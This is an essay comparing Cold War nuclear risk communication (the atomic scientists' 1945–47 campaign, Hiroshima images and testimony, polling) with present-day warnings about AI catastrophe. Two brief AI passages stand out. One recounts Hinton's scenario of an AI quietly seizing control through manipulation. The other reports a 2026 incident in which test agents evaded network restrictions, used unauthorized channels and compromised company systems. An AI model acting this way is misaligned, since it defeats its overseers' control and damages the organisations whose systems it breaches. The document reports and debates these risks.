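# Cold War nuclear risk communication and its lessons for warnings about AI catastrophe

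## The nuclear danger, the AI warnings and how effects are judged

Nuclear risk communication is the effort to tell non-specialists what nuclear weapons do, how likely a nuclear war is, and what anyone can do about it. It began within days of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and continued through the Cold War, the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union that ended in 1991. Scientists, governments, film-makers and protest movements all took part, some to warn and some to reassure. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) now look to that record for precedents. Some of them warn of AI catastrophe, meaning harm from AI on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control, or human extinction. Others think the warning is wrong or badly put. The usefulness of the precedents depends on what the earlier communicators achieved, which is harder to establish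 than the fame of their films and symbols would suggest.

### From Hiroshima to the end of the Cold War

On August 6, 1945, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and another on Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs killed more than 100,000 people. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both countries then built hydrogen bombs, which use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can release hundreds of times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States tested its first in 1952, and the Soviet Union caught up between 1953 and 1955. Tests on this scale spread fallout, the radioactive material that settles after a nuclear explosion, over people who lived far from any target. After the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, the warning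 time before an attack began to shrink from hours to about thirty minutes.

In October 1962 American spy planes found Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles, and President Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis led the two governments to set up a direct line between their capitals and, in 1963, to sign a treaty that ended most nuclear testing above ground. Détente, an easing of relations, followed, with a 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972.

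Détente was failing well before December 1979, when NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Tension peaked in 1983. A Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September, and the new missiles began to arrive in November. Some officials in Moscow apparently thought a NATO exercise that year might be cover for an attack, though historians still dispute how seriously they took the possibility. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and in 1987 signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

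The table gives the number of warheads in military hands. The figures up to 1995 come from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. Those for 2026 come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), who have since updated their count.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 37,591 |
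| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 62,924 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 30,114 |
| 2026 | about 3,700 | about 4,400 | about 9,745 |

A higher figure often appears in print, a peak of some 70,300 in 1986, but it includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. All these numbers are estimates, since governments keep the real ones secret. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, estimate that the two superpowers built about 97% of the roughly 125,000 warheads made by then. The American stockpile was smaller in 1985 than in 1965, although public alarm had faded and returned in between, so the size of an arsenal is a poor guide to public worry about it.

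### Deterrence and arms control

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. The threat works only if the side that is hit first can still hit back, so both superpowers hid missiles in submarines, buried others in hardened silos and kept part of their forces on constant alert. When both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking first. Strategists called this mutually assured destruction. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) describes it as a deadlock that made direct war between the superpowers less likely, although any miscalculation or mishap could still have led quickly toward annihilation.

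Deterrence also made public communication awkward, because a government's adversary and its own citizens could hear the same speeches. The government had to convince the adversary that it would use its nuclear weapons, while convincing its citizens that it would never have to.

Arms control means agreed limits on the number, type, testing or deployment of weapons. It requires neither friendship nor disarmament. Each side accepts a limit because the other side's limit makes it safer, provided each can check that the other is complying. Such agreements come slowly. McNamara points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, about 25 years after the first nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, the recognized nuclear states promised eventual disarmament and the other signatories promised not to acquire the bomb.

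The agreements also cover less than their reputation suggests. Kristensen and Norris observe that arms control treaties have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads and have left out short-range weapons and weapons in storage. Officials like to credit current or recent agreements for today's smaller arsenals, but by Kristensen and colleagues' count the overwhelming part of the reduction happened in the 1990s. A protest movement might claim credit for a treaty or for a fall in the number of weapons, which are separate events.

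### What people claim about AI

The core AI warning is that developers may build systems more capable than people and then fail to control them. McNamara cites a version of this warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who left Google in 2023. In Hinton's version, an AI system breaks a task into sub-goals. Gaining control would be a sub-goal of many different tasks, because power is useful for almost any task, and a sufficiently manipulative system might gain control without people noticing.

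Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes that estimate beside Hinton's remark that 10% was "not unreasonable". Hinton added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". By September the claim had reached American local television, where Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that people in the industry thought AI could exterminate humanity within the decade.

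The critics object to different things. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet, which brought great change but remained tools. Vermeer, in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), argues that killing every human would be hard even for AI. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) questions whether AI agents, programs that carry out tasks independently, act from any will of their own. It still expects trouble, because governments or criminals could do terrible damage with software that isn't autonomous.

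Harford reports rival forecasts from a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for scoring experts' predictions. The project's AI systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Hubinger had in mind a worse disaster by an earlier date, so the disagreement is wider than the percentages suggest. It is hard to say which forecast deserves more trust, because neither people nor AI systems have a track record of predicting events of this kind.

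Both camps use the nuclear comparison. Those who warn about AI treat the bomb as the standard example of a danger to everyone that governments took seriously and enemies managed to limit. A one-sentence statement in 2023, signed by hundreds of AI researchers and executives, placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Proposals for AI institutions also followed nuclear models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists the UN Secretary-General's call for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency and a suggestion from Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, for one modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposed a draft agreement based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*.

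Critics draw other lessons from the same decades. Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies carry catastrophic risks but find the differences more important, and they would rather copy agreements on conduct at sea and in outer space. *Today's AI Threat*, a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, goes further and argues that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, the severe cooling predicted to follow when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, because that harm would spread uncertainly through connected systems. People who want to develop AI faster can also use the nuclear comparison. McNamara notes that Vladimir Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet bomb program, and warns that talk of an arms race intensifies the competition.

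### Differences that change the communicator's task

People who warned about nuclear war could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki as proof that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city. The effects of a war with thousands of hydrogen bombs still had to be forecast, and experts disagreed about how many people would die and whether shelters would help. AI has not yet caused mass deaths, which Klyman and Piliero list among its differences from nuclear weapons. Audiences therefore have to judge the reasoning behind AI warnings with little direct evidence.

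Tetlock usually deals with vague predictions by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, but Harford notes that this is not wholly satisfactory when the event is human extinction. Smaller harms can be observed and might provide evidence about larger ones. The closest example so far is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got around network restrictions, communicated through unauthorized channels and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two sides disagree about whether this was a small version of the predicted catastrophe or an ordinary security failure. The lack of evidence also matters politically. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* relies on the principle that a liberal state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that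 reasonable people can reject, and asks whether anyone has justified the published estimates well enough to meet that standard.

Nuclear weapons and AI also differ in who owns them. Governments developed nuclear weapons and guarded them closely, whereas firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Antinuclear campaigners could address the state that owned the weapons, but the roughly 150 people who called for a treaty between the United States and China on November 14, 2026 did so outside the San Francisco headquarters of a company, OpenAI.

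Some of those who warn about AI also own companies that sell it. Atomic scientists had interests of their own, but they were not selling bombs to the people they warned. When Anthropic registered to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors in its filing that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and firms about to go public commonly list many, so the sentence is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe than it looks. The risk section's length is more unusual, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the danger.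 Listeners can take a warning from such a source as an expert's admission or as a commercial maneuver, and the Breakthrough Journal article describes people doing both.

The last difference is that AI has customers, whereas hardly anyone in 1955 got daily use out of a hydrogen bomb. Deterrence may have kept people safe, but they had to take that on trust. Nuclear power did promise a civilian benefit, but Klyman and Piliero stress that inspectors can tell a power program from a weapons program by whether it enriches uranium to bomb grade or reprocesses plutonium. With AI, the same system may be both helpful and dangerous. A model that helps chemists find drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent.

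By March 2026, 51% of Americans said they had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Yet *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports, from a June 2026 survey, that concern has grown over the years. *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI* (Knight, 2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited. Still, people who hear that AI may end the world can compare that claim with their own experience of using AI, such as getting help with a tax form. The halt that some call for would also require them to give something up.

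### Four kinds of effect

A warning can succeed in several ways, and people who say that one "worked" often don't specify which. One is by raising an issue's salience, which is how much the issue is on people's minds, as distinct from what they think of it. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name or rank the issues that matter most. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

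Beliefs and attitudes are what people think is true and whether they approve of it. In the same survey, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Political action is what people do to influence a government, such as voting, marching, donating or writing to a legislator. For example, hundreds marched through London in November 2026 to demand a pause in advanced AI, as Yeni Şafak reported in *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

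Policy means what governments then do, through laws, treaties, budgets and deployments. McNamara says expert criticism contributed to the Biden administration's move in October 2023 from voluntary AI guidelines to an executive order with binding rules. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so even a real effect on policy may not last.

Attention does not always change minds, changed minds do not always lead to protest, and protest does not always change the law. Jain's survey offers direct evidence of one such gap, since 25% of voters expected extinction to be likely but left AI out of their top two issues. They made up more than nine in ten of those who held the belief. Polling itself may be part of the explanation, because a question about extinction brings up a subject that the respondent may not have thought about all week. In an older YouGov poll, 46% of Americans said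 they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

An issue can also become more salient without people changing their beliefs about it. Jain gives the example of abortion. Ending the constitutional right to it was already unpopular before the Supreme Court did so in 2022, but until the ruling came, polls gave little sign of how much it would hurt Republicans. A film about nuclear war might similarly get people talking for a week without changing anyone's view of missiles. To show that the film changed views, a researcher has to ask the same question before and after the film, preferably also of people who did not watch it.

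The drop from belief to action is steeper. Twenty-seven percent of American voters is tens of millions of people, but about 150 marched to OpenAI. Marching is only one form of action, and a demanding one, but that doesn't fully explain such a large gap. Some people may be frightened but see nothing useful to do, or may lack political efficacy, the belief that their own or collective political action can change what government does.

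The link between political action and policy is the hardest to establish, because governments have their own reasons for acting. Some safety measures did not require public protest. For example, American officials shared with the Soviet Union the idea of electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a warhead, a case Klyman and Piliero present as a model for AI. Where there were protests, timing reveals little about their effect. The world's stock of warheads peaked in 1986, a few years after the largest antinuclear demonstrations of the Cold War. This is equally consistent with a movement that worked slowly and with one that failed while the arsenals kept growing, until a Soviet leader sought cuts for economic reasons. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence from inside the governments, such as minutes, draft negotiating positions, and what officials wrote privately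 about the protesters.

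## The atomic scientists' campaign of 1945 to 1947

The first organized warnings about nuclear weapons came from scientists who had built them in the Manhattan Project, America's secret wartime bomb program. Between 1945 and 1947 they campaigned for civilian rather than military control of atomic research in the United States, and for an international authority to control atomic energy everywhere. Congress adopted a version of civilian control, but the international authority was never created. By 1951 one of the scientists' leaders thought the campaign had encouraged the reliance on atomic weapons that it had set out to prevent.

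### From a secret report to a public campaign

On June 11, 1945, five weeks before the first test explosion, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory completed a secret paper for the government. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) described themselves as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which other people knew nothing. They urged the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island, because a surprise attack would lose the United States the trust it needed to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons afterward. The paper had little effect, and two months later American planes bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

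The public waited almost a year to read the Franck Report. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted it, asked for its release in January 1946, and the censors made cuts before it was published that May. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that some of the cuts had no technical justification. In one deleted sentence, as far as he could read it under the crossings-out, the scientists feared that other nations would come to see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

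After Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project's military commander, General Leslie Groves, asked the scientists to keep quiet, and they did for two months, until the May–Johnson bill. The War Department had written the bill in a hurry to settle who would run atomic research in peacetime, and many scientists read it as a plan for permanent military control. *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (Drueding, 2004) recounts that by October 31, people from every major project laboratory had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at its Washington office that November were 35 or older. Prominent scientists who already advised the government, such as J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, stayed out. The Federation soon admitted scientists who had not worked on the bomb and became the Federation of American Scientists.

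Rabinowitch and others in Chicago also founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945, two years before the magazine introduced its Doomsday Clock. In 1946 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard created the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, with Einstein as chairman, to pay for public education. The committee set out to raise $1 million.

### No secret and no defense

"There is no secret and there is no defense," Einstein (1947) wrote in a fundraising letter for the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. He argued that control was therefore possible only if the peoples of the world understood the danger and insisted on control.

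The scientists were right that secrecy would not protect the American monopoly for long. Franck and colleagues pointed out that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American work within a few years. They argued that buying up the world's uranium would not stop the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land and would surely find some of its own. According to Wellerstein, Groves was trying to corner the ores in the belief that this would work. The report estimated that other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

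The claim about defense rested on the power of a single bomb. Air defenses that shot down most of an attacking force had been good enough against ordinary explosives, but now each plane that got through could destroy a city. The physicist Edward Condon also warned that saboteurs could hide a bomb as powerful as 20,000 tons of TNT under the counter of a candy store, and that guarding against this would turn the United States into a police state. The only physical protection Franck and colleagues could think of was to scatter the country's people and factories so thinly that no 500 square miles would be worth attacking. They admitted this would be staggeringly difficult.

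The remaining option was international control. The report proposed either rationing uranium ore, so that no country had enough to make bombs, or letting countries mine freely while inspectors accounted for every pound. By November 1946 the Emergency Committee had reduced the case to six statements for the public, which Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Atomic Scientists and Albert Einstein* (1946) printed in full. The committee argued, among other things, that atomic bombs were cheap, that preparing for atomic war was futile, and that the only solution was international control and, ultimately, the elimination of war.

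The step from "no defense" to "therefore international control" is weak because governments had another option, deterrence. Franck and colleagues had considered it, but they thought that an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and that American bombers might not be able to retaliate effectively. This was a reasonable worry in 1945, before either side could hide missiles in submarines. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), an introduction to the movement's best-known book, concedes that the book's contributors expected deterrence to be much less reliable than it seems to have been during the Cold War.

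It also concedes that none of them foresaw the Cold War and that they hardly treated Russia as a potential enemy. Franck and colleagues had written that only a lack of mutual trust could stand in the way of an agreement. They were right about the obstacle but understated its size.

### A bomb over Manhattan

*One World or None* (Masters and Way, 1946) collected essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Niels Bohr and others, including General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces. The 79-page paperback cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies. An animated film with the same title carried its message to people who didn't read the book.

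Philip Morrison, a physicist who had been among the first Americans to inspect Hiroshima, wrote the opening chapter of *One World or None*. He described an atomic explosion above Third Avenue and East 20th Street in New York. In his account, quoted in a Pace University history of nuclear New York, old men on park benches are burned black on the side toward the bomb, and children lie dead who had been "hurrying home to lunch". Hiroshima was far away, and many American readers had thought of its people as the enemy a year earlier. Morrison described the same injuries in a place those readers knew. Time's *Science* column, which put the death toll in his scenario at 300,000, called the book "a calm, hair-raising warning" and recommended it to Americans who would like to die a natural death.

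The campaigners deliberately used fear, reasoning that people who could vividly picture atomic destruction would demand that their leaders remove the danger. The Franck Report had already made this argument, saying "one can be certain" that Americans would support every attempt to make the use of atomic weapons impossible once they knew what the weapons could do. The scientists based their forecast of a Soviet bomb on physics, but the report supported its prediction about public opinion only with a comparison to poison gas, which Americans had told pollsters they did not want to use against Japan.

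Popular magazines also frightened the public. *Life* published "The 36-Hour War" three months after Hiroshima, and a 1947 article in *Reader's Digest* imagined the deaths of 389,101 New Yorkers. In *Life*'s scenario, 40 million Americans die but the United States still wins. This scenario could scare a reader as much as Morrison's chapter, yet lead them to conclude that the country needed more bombs.

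### Civilian control at home, deadlock abroad

The May–Johnson bill proposed a part-time commission with a full-time administrator. It neither required nor barred military officers in these posts, and Drueding, who sympathizes with the scientists, does not think the bill was an overt grab for military control. But a breach of its severe secrecy rules could bring ten years in prison, or thirty if the offender meant to harm the United States. Scientists also complained that other countries would read the bill as preparation for war.

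The atomic scientists' protests probably mattered. A congressional committee had closed its hearings on the May-Johnson bill after a single day, and reopened them largely because the scientists objected. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence signed a telegram supporting the bill, but Oppenheimer then told Congress that "you could do almost anything under that bill", which probably hurt its chances. By December 1945 the bill had effectively failed. The scientists then backed a bill from Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946 and put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of atomic energy.

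The scientists helped defeat the May–Johnson bill as expert witnesses, raising objections to a specific text before a body that could vote on it. Fear of a bombed Manhattan, as depicted in *One World or None*, can't explain the defeat, because the book had not yet come out. Their victory was smaller than it looked. Congress tightened the McMahon bill as worries about Soviet spying grew, and the historian Paul Boyer thinks the resulting 1946 Act created only the appearance of civilian control. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, quotes a furious 1948 letter from the physicist Louis Ridenour, who had supported the Act. He thought the Commission's leaders were afraid to upset conservatives in Congress and the armed forces.

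The campaign for international control began with a similar success. In October 1945 President Truman told Congress that scientists were practically unanimous that the theory behind the bomb was already widely known. Time's *International* pages reported that this paragraph of his message "changed everything" because it moved the discussion beyond whether to share a secret. Truman also proposed international talks. The following March, a group of State Department advisers that included Oppenheimer delivered a plan for an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous parts of the industry, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. The public could buy the plan for 20 cents as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

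Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had appointed as negotiator, took a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. Each government asked the other to take the larger initial risk. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

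American public opinion could do little about this. The scientists generally approved of the American plan and thought the Soviet alternative unworkable, so they were asking for little change from their own government. They needed to persuade people in Moscow, where nobody could run a campaign like theirs. Time's *Atomic Age* (1947) described the Emergency Committee's members as unhappy when they met in July 1947. Harold Urey, the vice-chairman, expected no progress at the United Nations and believed that war would be inevitable once the Soviet Union had the bomb. The committee called for a supranational government and declared that "nothing less is realistic".

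### Whether fear fed the arms race

That summer David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained that the public had been living on horror stories for two years. He said that "scaring the daylights out of everyone so no one can think" would get the country nowhere, and that fear was "an unreliable ally". His job gave him a reason to prefer cheerful talk about atomic power, but he was sympathetic to the scientists' cause and had chaired the group that wrote the State Department's plan for international control. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, points out that critics of a 1983 television film about nuclear war repeated his complaint.

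Rabinowitch judged the campaign more harshly in the Bulletin in January 1951. By then the Soviet Union had the bomb, Truman had approved work on the hydrogen bomb, and some Americans were calling for atomic attacks in Korea. Rabinowitch wrote that the scientists had left the public "half-educated", because people had learned that the bomb was terrible but not that negotiation was the way out. He thought that scientists, in trying to frighten people into being rational, had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

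Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, builds on this confession to argue that the scientists taught Americans to be afraid and offered a single remedy, which depended on Soviet agreement. When the remedy failed, the fear remained, and most people concluded that safety lay in having more and bigger weapons than anyone else. Boyer says this is why the public overwhelmingly backed the hydrogen bomb. He even says that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the time were "rooted in the very terror" that the scientists had cultivated. Boyer himself opposed the arms race and had worked for the nuclear freeze, the 1980s campaign to halt it.

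The rival explanation is that hostility between the American and Soviet governments would have produced an arms race whatever the scientists said. Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, before the Federation existed, so the scientists' public campaign did not influence that decision. Truman approved the hydrogen bomb a few months after the first Soviet test, and by Boyer's own account the scientists had lost most of their influence by then. Boyer accepts that Soviet policy and anti-communism in the United States contributed to that loss. From 1947, scientists who had been active in the movement or in other left-wing causes had growing trouble getting security clearances, and Condon spent years under suspicion of associating with spies. Szilard blamed the drift toward war in late 1947 on the failure of the two governments to reach a settlement.

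The evidence therefore does not support Boyer's claim about the roots of the arms race. A narrower claim remains plausible, that fear made a larger arsenal more popular than it would otherwise have been. The public did rally to the hydrogen bomb, which the government could build without the Soviet agreement that a treaty required. But nobody compared the opinions of people who had read Morrison with those of people who hadn't, and in a 1946 survey most Americans said they did not worry much about the bomb. Rabinowitch's testimony is valuable because he was there, but he was also a disappointed organizer and may have overrated the harm the campaign did.

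### Comparison with AI researchers

Geoffrey Hinton and Evan Hubinger have the same kind of standing as the atomic scientists because they warn about a technology they helped to develop. But in 1945 the rank and file did most of the campaigning while senior figures urged them to trust the government, whereas company executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. Many atomic scientists were also returning to universities when they began to campaign, but Hubinger works for a company that is still building the systems he warns about.

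The atomic scientists could calculate how many square miles of a city a bomb would destroy. Hinton admits that nobody can make a comparable calculation for AI, so an AI researcher's inside knowledge is a weaker guide to the size of the danger than a bomb designer's was in 1946.

The remedies are more alike, since the marchers at OpenAI who wanted a treaty with China were asking, as the Emergency Committee had, for something their own government could not deliver alone. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Rabinowitch helped to found, now asks for less. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), by the magazine's experts, lists AI among the threats to humanity and recommends that the United States, Russia and China discuss guidelines for its use in their armed forces, particularly in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

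## Hiroshima: images and survivor testimony

Philip Morrison could describe the injuries at Hiroshima because he was one of the few Americans who had been there. In 1945 most Americans saw aerial photographs of a mushroom cloud and a flattened city. Hiroshima took decades to become the example people think of when they imagine nuclear war, and officials in both the United States and Japan kept some of the most revealing pictures from the public.

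### Damage to structures

In September 1945 the American occupation authorities imposed a press code on Japan, and for four years their censors used it to cut or delay accounts of the bombings, including medical papers and survivors' poems. The Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett got a story from Hiroshima about a lethal "atomic plague" into a London newspaper that September, but censors stopped the dispatches that the American reporter George Weller wrote in Nagasaki.

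Newsreels reached far more people than either man. Gaulkin (2019), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reviewed several from 1946 and 1947 and found excited accounts of wrecked buildings that barely mentioned human suffering. One of them, the War Department's *Tale of Two Cities*, drew selectively on film the Americans had confiscated. The pattern lasted into the next decade. According to the magazine Film Comment, a New York film society obtained the first part of a government film in 1951, subtitled "Damage to Structures", but could not get the second, "Damage to People".

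### Hersey's six survivors and Stimson's reply

John Hersey, a war correspondent, went to Hiroshima in the spring of 1946 and interviewed survivors. The New Yorker devoted its entire August 31 issue to his article of about 30,000 words. Hersey followed six people: a clerk, a tailor's widow with three children, two doctors, a German priest and a Methodist pastor, Kiyoshi Tanimoto. He began with what each was doing at the moment of the explosion, then moved between them through the following hours and weeks.

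Hersey told readers mostly what the six had seen and understood at the time. They didn't know what had hit them, or why people without visible injuries began to sicken and die. Hersey wrote flatly and offered no opinion on whether the United States should have dropped the bomb. The six were not typical of the city, since four were doctors or clergymen and all survived, but they had jobs and children, and American readers could follow them as individuals.

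The issue sold out, the ABC radio network broadcast the full text over four evenings, and a book club sent free copies to its members. Most readers who wrote to the magazine praised the article. Its other effects are harder to determine. Hersey did not advocate any policy, and a reader could feel sorry for the tailor's widow and still believe that the bomb had saved her own husband from having to invade Japan.

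Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war when the bombs fell, defended the bombing in Harper's Magazine in February 1947. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a wartime adviser on the bomb, had urged him to write the article because Conant feared that criticism of the bombing would shape how the next generation learned about it. Stimson called the bombing "our least abhorrent choice". He argued that Japan had shown no sign of accepting surrender on Allied terms, that an invasion might have cost over a million American casualties, and that only a great shock would let the emperor end the war. He also responded to the Franck Report's proposal for a demonstration, writing that the government's advisers had considered one and rejected it, partly because a dud would have been worse than no demonstration.

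Historians have since challenged parts of this account. Most of the wartime estimates of invasion casualties they have found were much lower than Stimson's figure, and they still argue over how much the Soviet declaration of war, two days after Hiroshima, contributed to the surrender. But Stimson's argument for the bombing could coexist with the experience Hersey had given his readers, and for many Americans it apparently did. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a social psychologist's review of more than 50 studies, found that the typical American thought the bombing of Japan necessary and proper but no longer accepted the use of such weapons.

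### Approval of the bombing since 1945

Gallup found in August 1945 that 85% of Americans approved of the bombing. In a Roper poll for Fortune magazine that autumn, nearly a quarter wished the United States had dropped many more bombs before Japan had a chance to surrender. Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025) recounts that approval later fell. Gallup put it at 53% in 1990 and between 53% and 59% in four more surveys up to 2005. In 2015, 56% told Pew that the bombing was justified.

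In June 2025, 35% of respondents to a Pew survey said the bombing was justified, 31% said it was not, and a third were not sure. The share who said it was justified was much lower than in 2015, but the 2015 survey had not offered "not sure" as an answer, and Pew had also moved from telephone interviews to a survey that most people completed online. The share who called the bombing unjustified hardly changed, from 34% to 31%. Some of the apparent fall in support probably comes from people who would have said "justified" if pressed to choose.

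Among Americans aged 65 and over, 48% thought the bombing was justified, compared with 27% of those under 30. The deaths of people who remembered the war may explain part of the long decline in support. Pew's series has no data between 1945 and 1990, so it can't be used to measure what effect Hersey or Stimson had.

### The Hiroshima Maidens and the lost footage

In May 1955, twenty-five young women scarred by the bomb flew to New York for plastic surgery. Newspapers called them the Hiroshima Maidens. Norman Cousins, editor of the Saturday Review, had organized the visit with Tanimoto, the pastor from Hersey's article. Surgeons at Mount Sinai Hospital operated without charge, and Quaker families hosted the women. State Department officials worried that the visit would stir up feeling against nuclear weapons.

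The Hiroshima Maidens, young women scarred by the bomb, came to the United States for surgery in May 1955, and their visit seems to have prompted generosity more than anything else. That month Kiyoshi Tanimoto, a minister and survivor who had helped arrange the trip, appeared on the television program *This Is Your Life*, where the producers surprised him with the copilot of the plane that had bombed Hiroshima. Two of the women sat behind a screen that showed only their silhouettes, and many viewers sent money. Americans were meeting survivors as patients, whom they could help without reconsidering the bombing or the larger weapons the government was then testing.

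Japanese cameramen had already filmed such injuries in the autumn of 1945. According to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *History of Hiroshima*, Sueo Ito, one of the directors, said the crew had wanted to tell the world through the Red Cross how cruel the bombings were. The distributor Marty Gross Films says that American troops arrested the filmmakers and that the two sides then worked together on a scientific record. The Center for Japanese Studies' *Production Materials from The Effects of the Atomic Bomb* describes the result as "a mind-numbingly boring science film" from one perspective and a horror film from another. IDFA's *Hiroshima-Nagasaki, August 1945* notes that the Americans confiscated the footage.

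The United States returned a copy of the footage to Japan in 1967. Japan's education ministry cut 13 minutes about the effects on people before letting the public see it, because it considered the scenes too cruel. The return also alerted Erik Barnouw, a historian of broadcasting at Columbia University, to the footage. He obtained it in Washington and made a 16-minute documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki, August 1945*. He added a few scenes from American sources and an English narration read by a Japanese woman and an American man, according to VPRO's *Hiroshima-Nagasaki, August 1945*. The commercial networks declined to air the film, and public television showed it in August 1970, 25 years after the bombings.

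Granberg and Faye's study *Sensitizing people by making the abstract concrete*, published in 1972, measured the effect of Barnouw's film on its viewers, which researchers had not done for Hersey's article. According to Fiske's summary, the film increased people's reported anxiety and reduced their wish to survive a nuclear war, but had no effect on their preferences about nuclear policy. She gives neither the number of viewers nor how long the effects lasted, so the study is weak evidence on its own, though research on a 1983 television film about nuclear war found much the same.

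The drop in people's wish to survive is the strangest of these results. It might make someone determined to prevent a war, or it might just be despair, and we can't tell which from a question about survival. It isn't surprising that policy preferences didn't change. The film showed what two bombs had done to people, and both supporters and opponents of a larger arsenal could say they were trying to stop that from happening again.

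Granberg and Faye's title names the problem that Barnouw's film addressed, which is that people think of nuclear war abstractly. Fiske found that Americans asked to describe a nuclear war in 1954 and in 1982 gave similar answers. They spoke more of material destruction than of human suffering, and in the 1982 survey their answers had about twice as much abstract content as concrete. "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up," one person said. Hiroshima survivors, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human misery.

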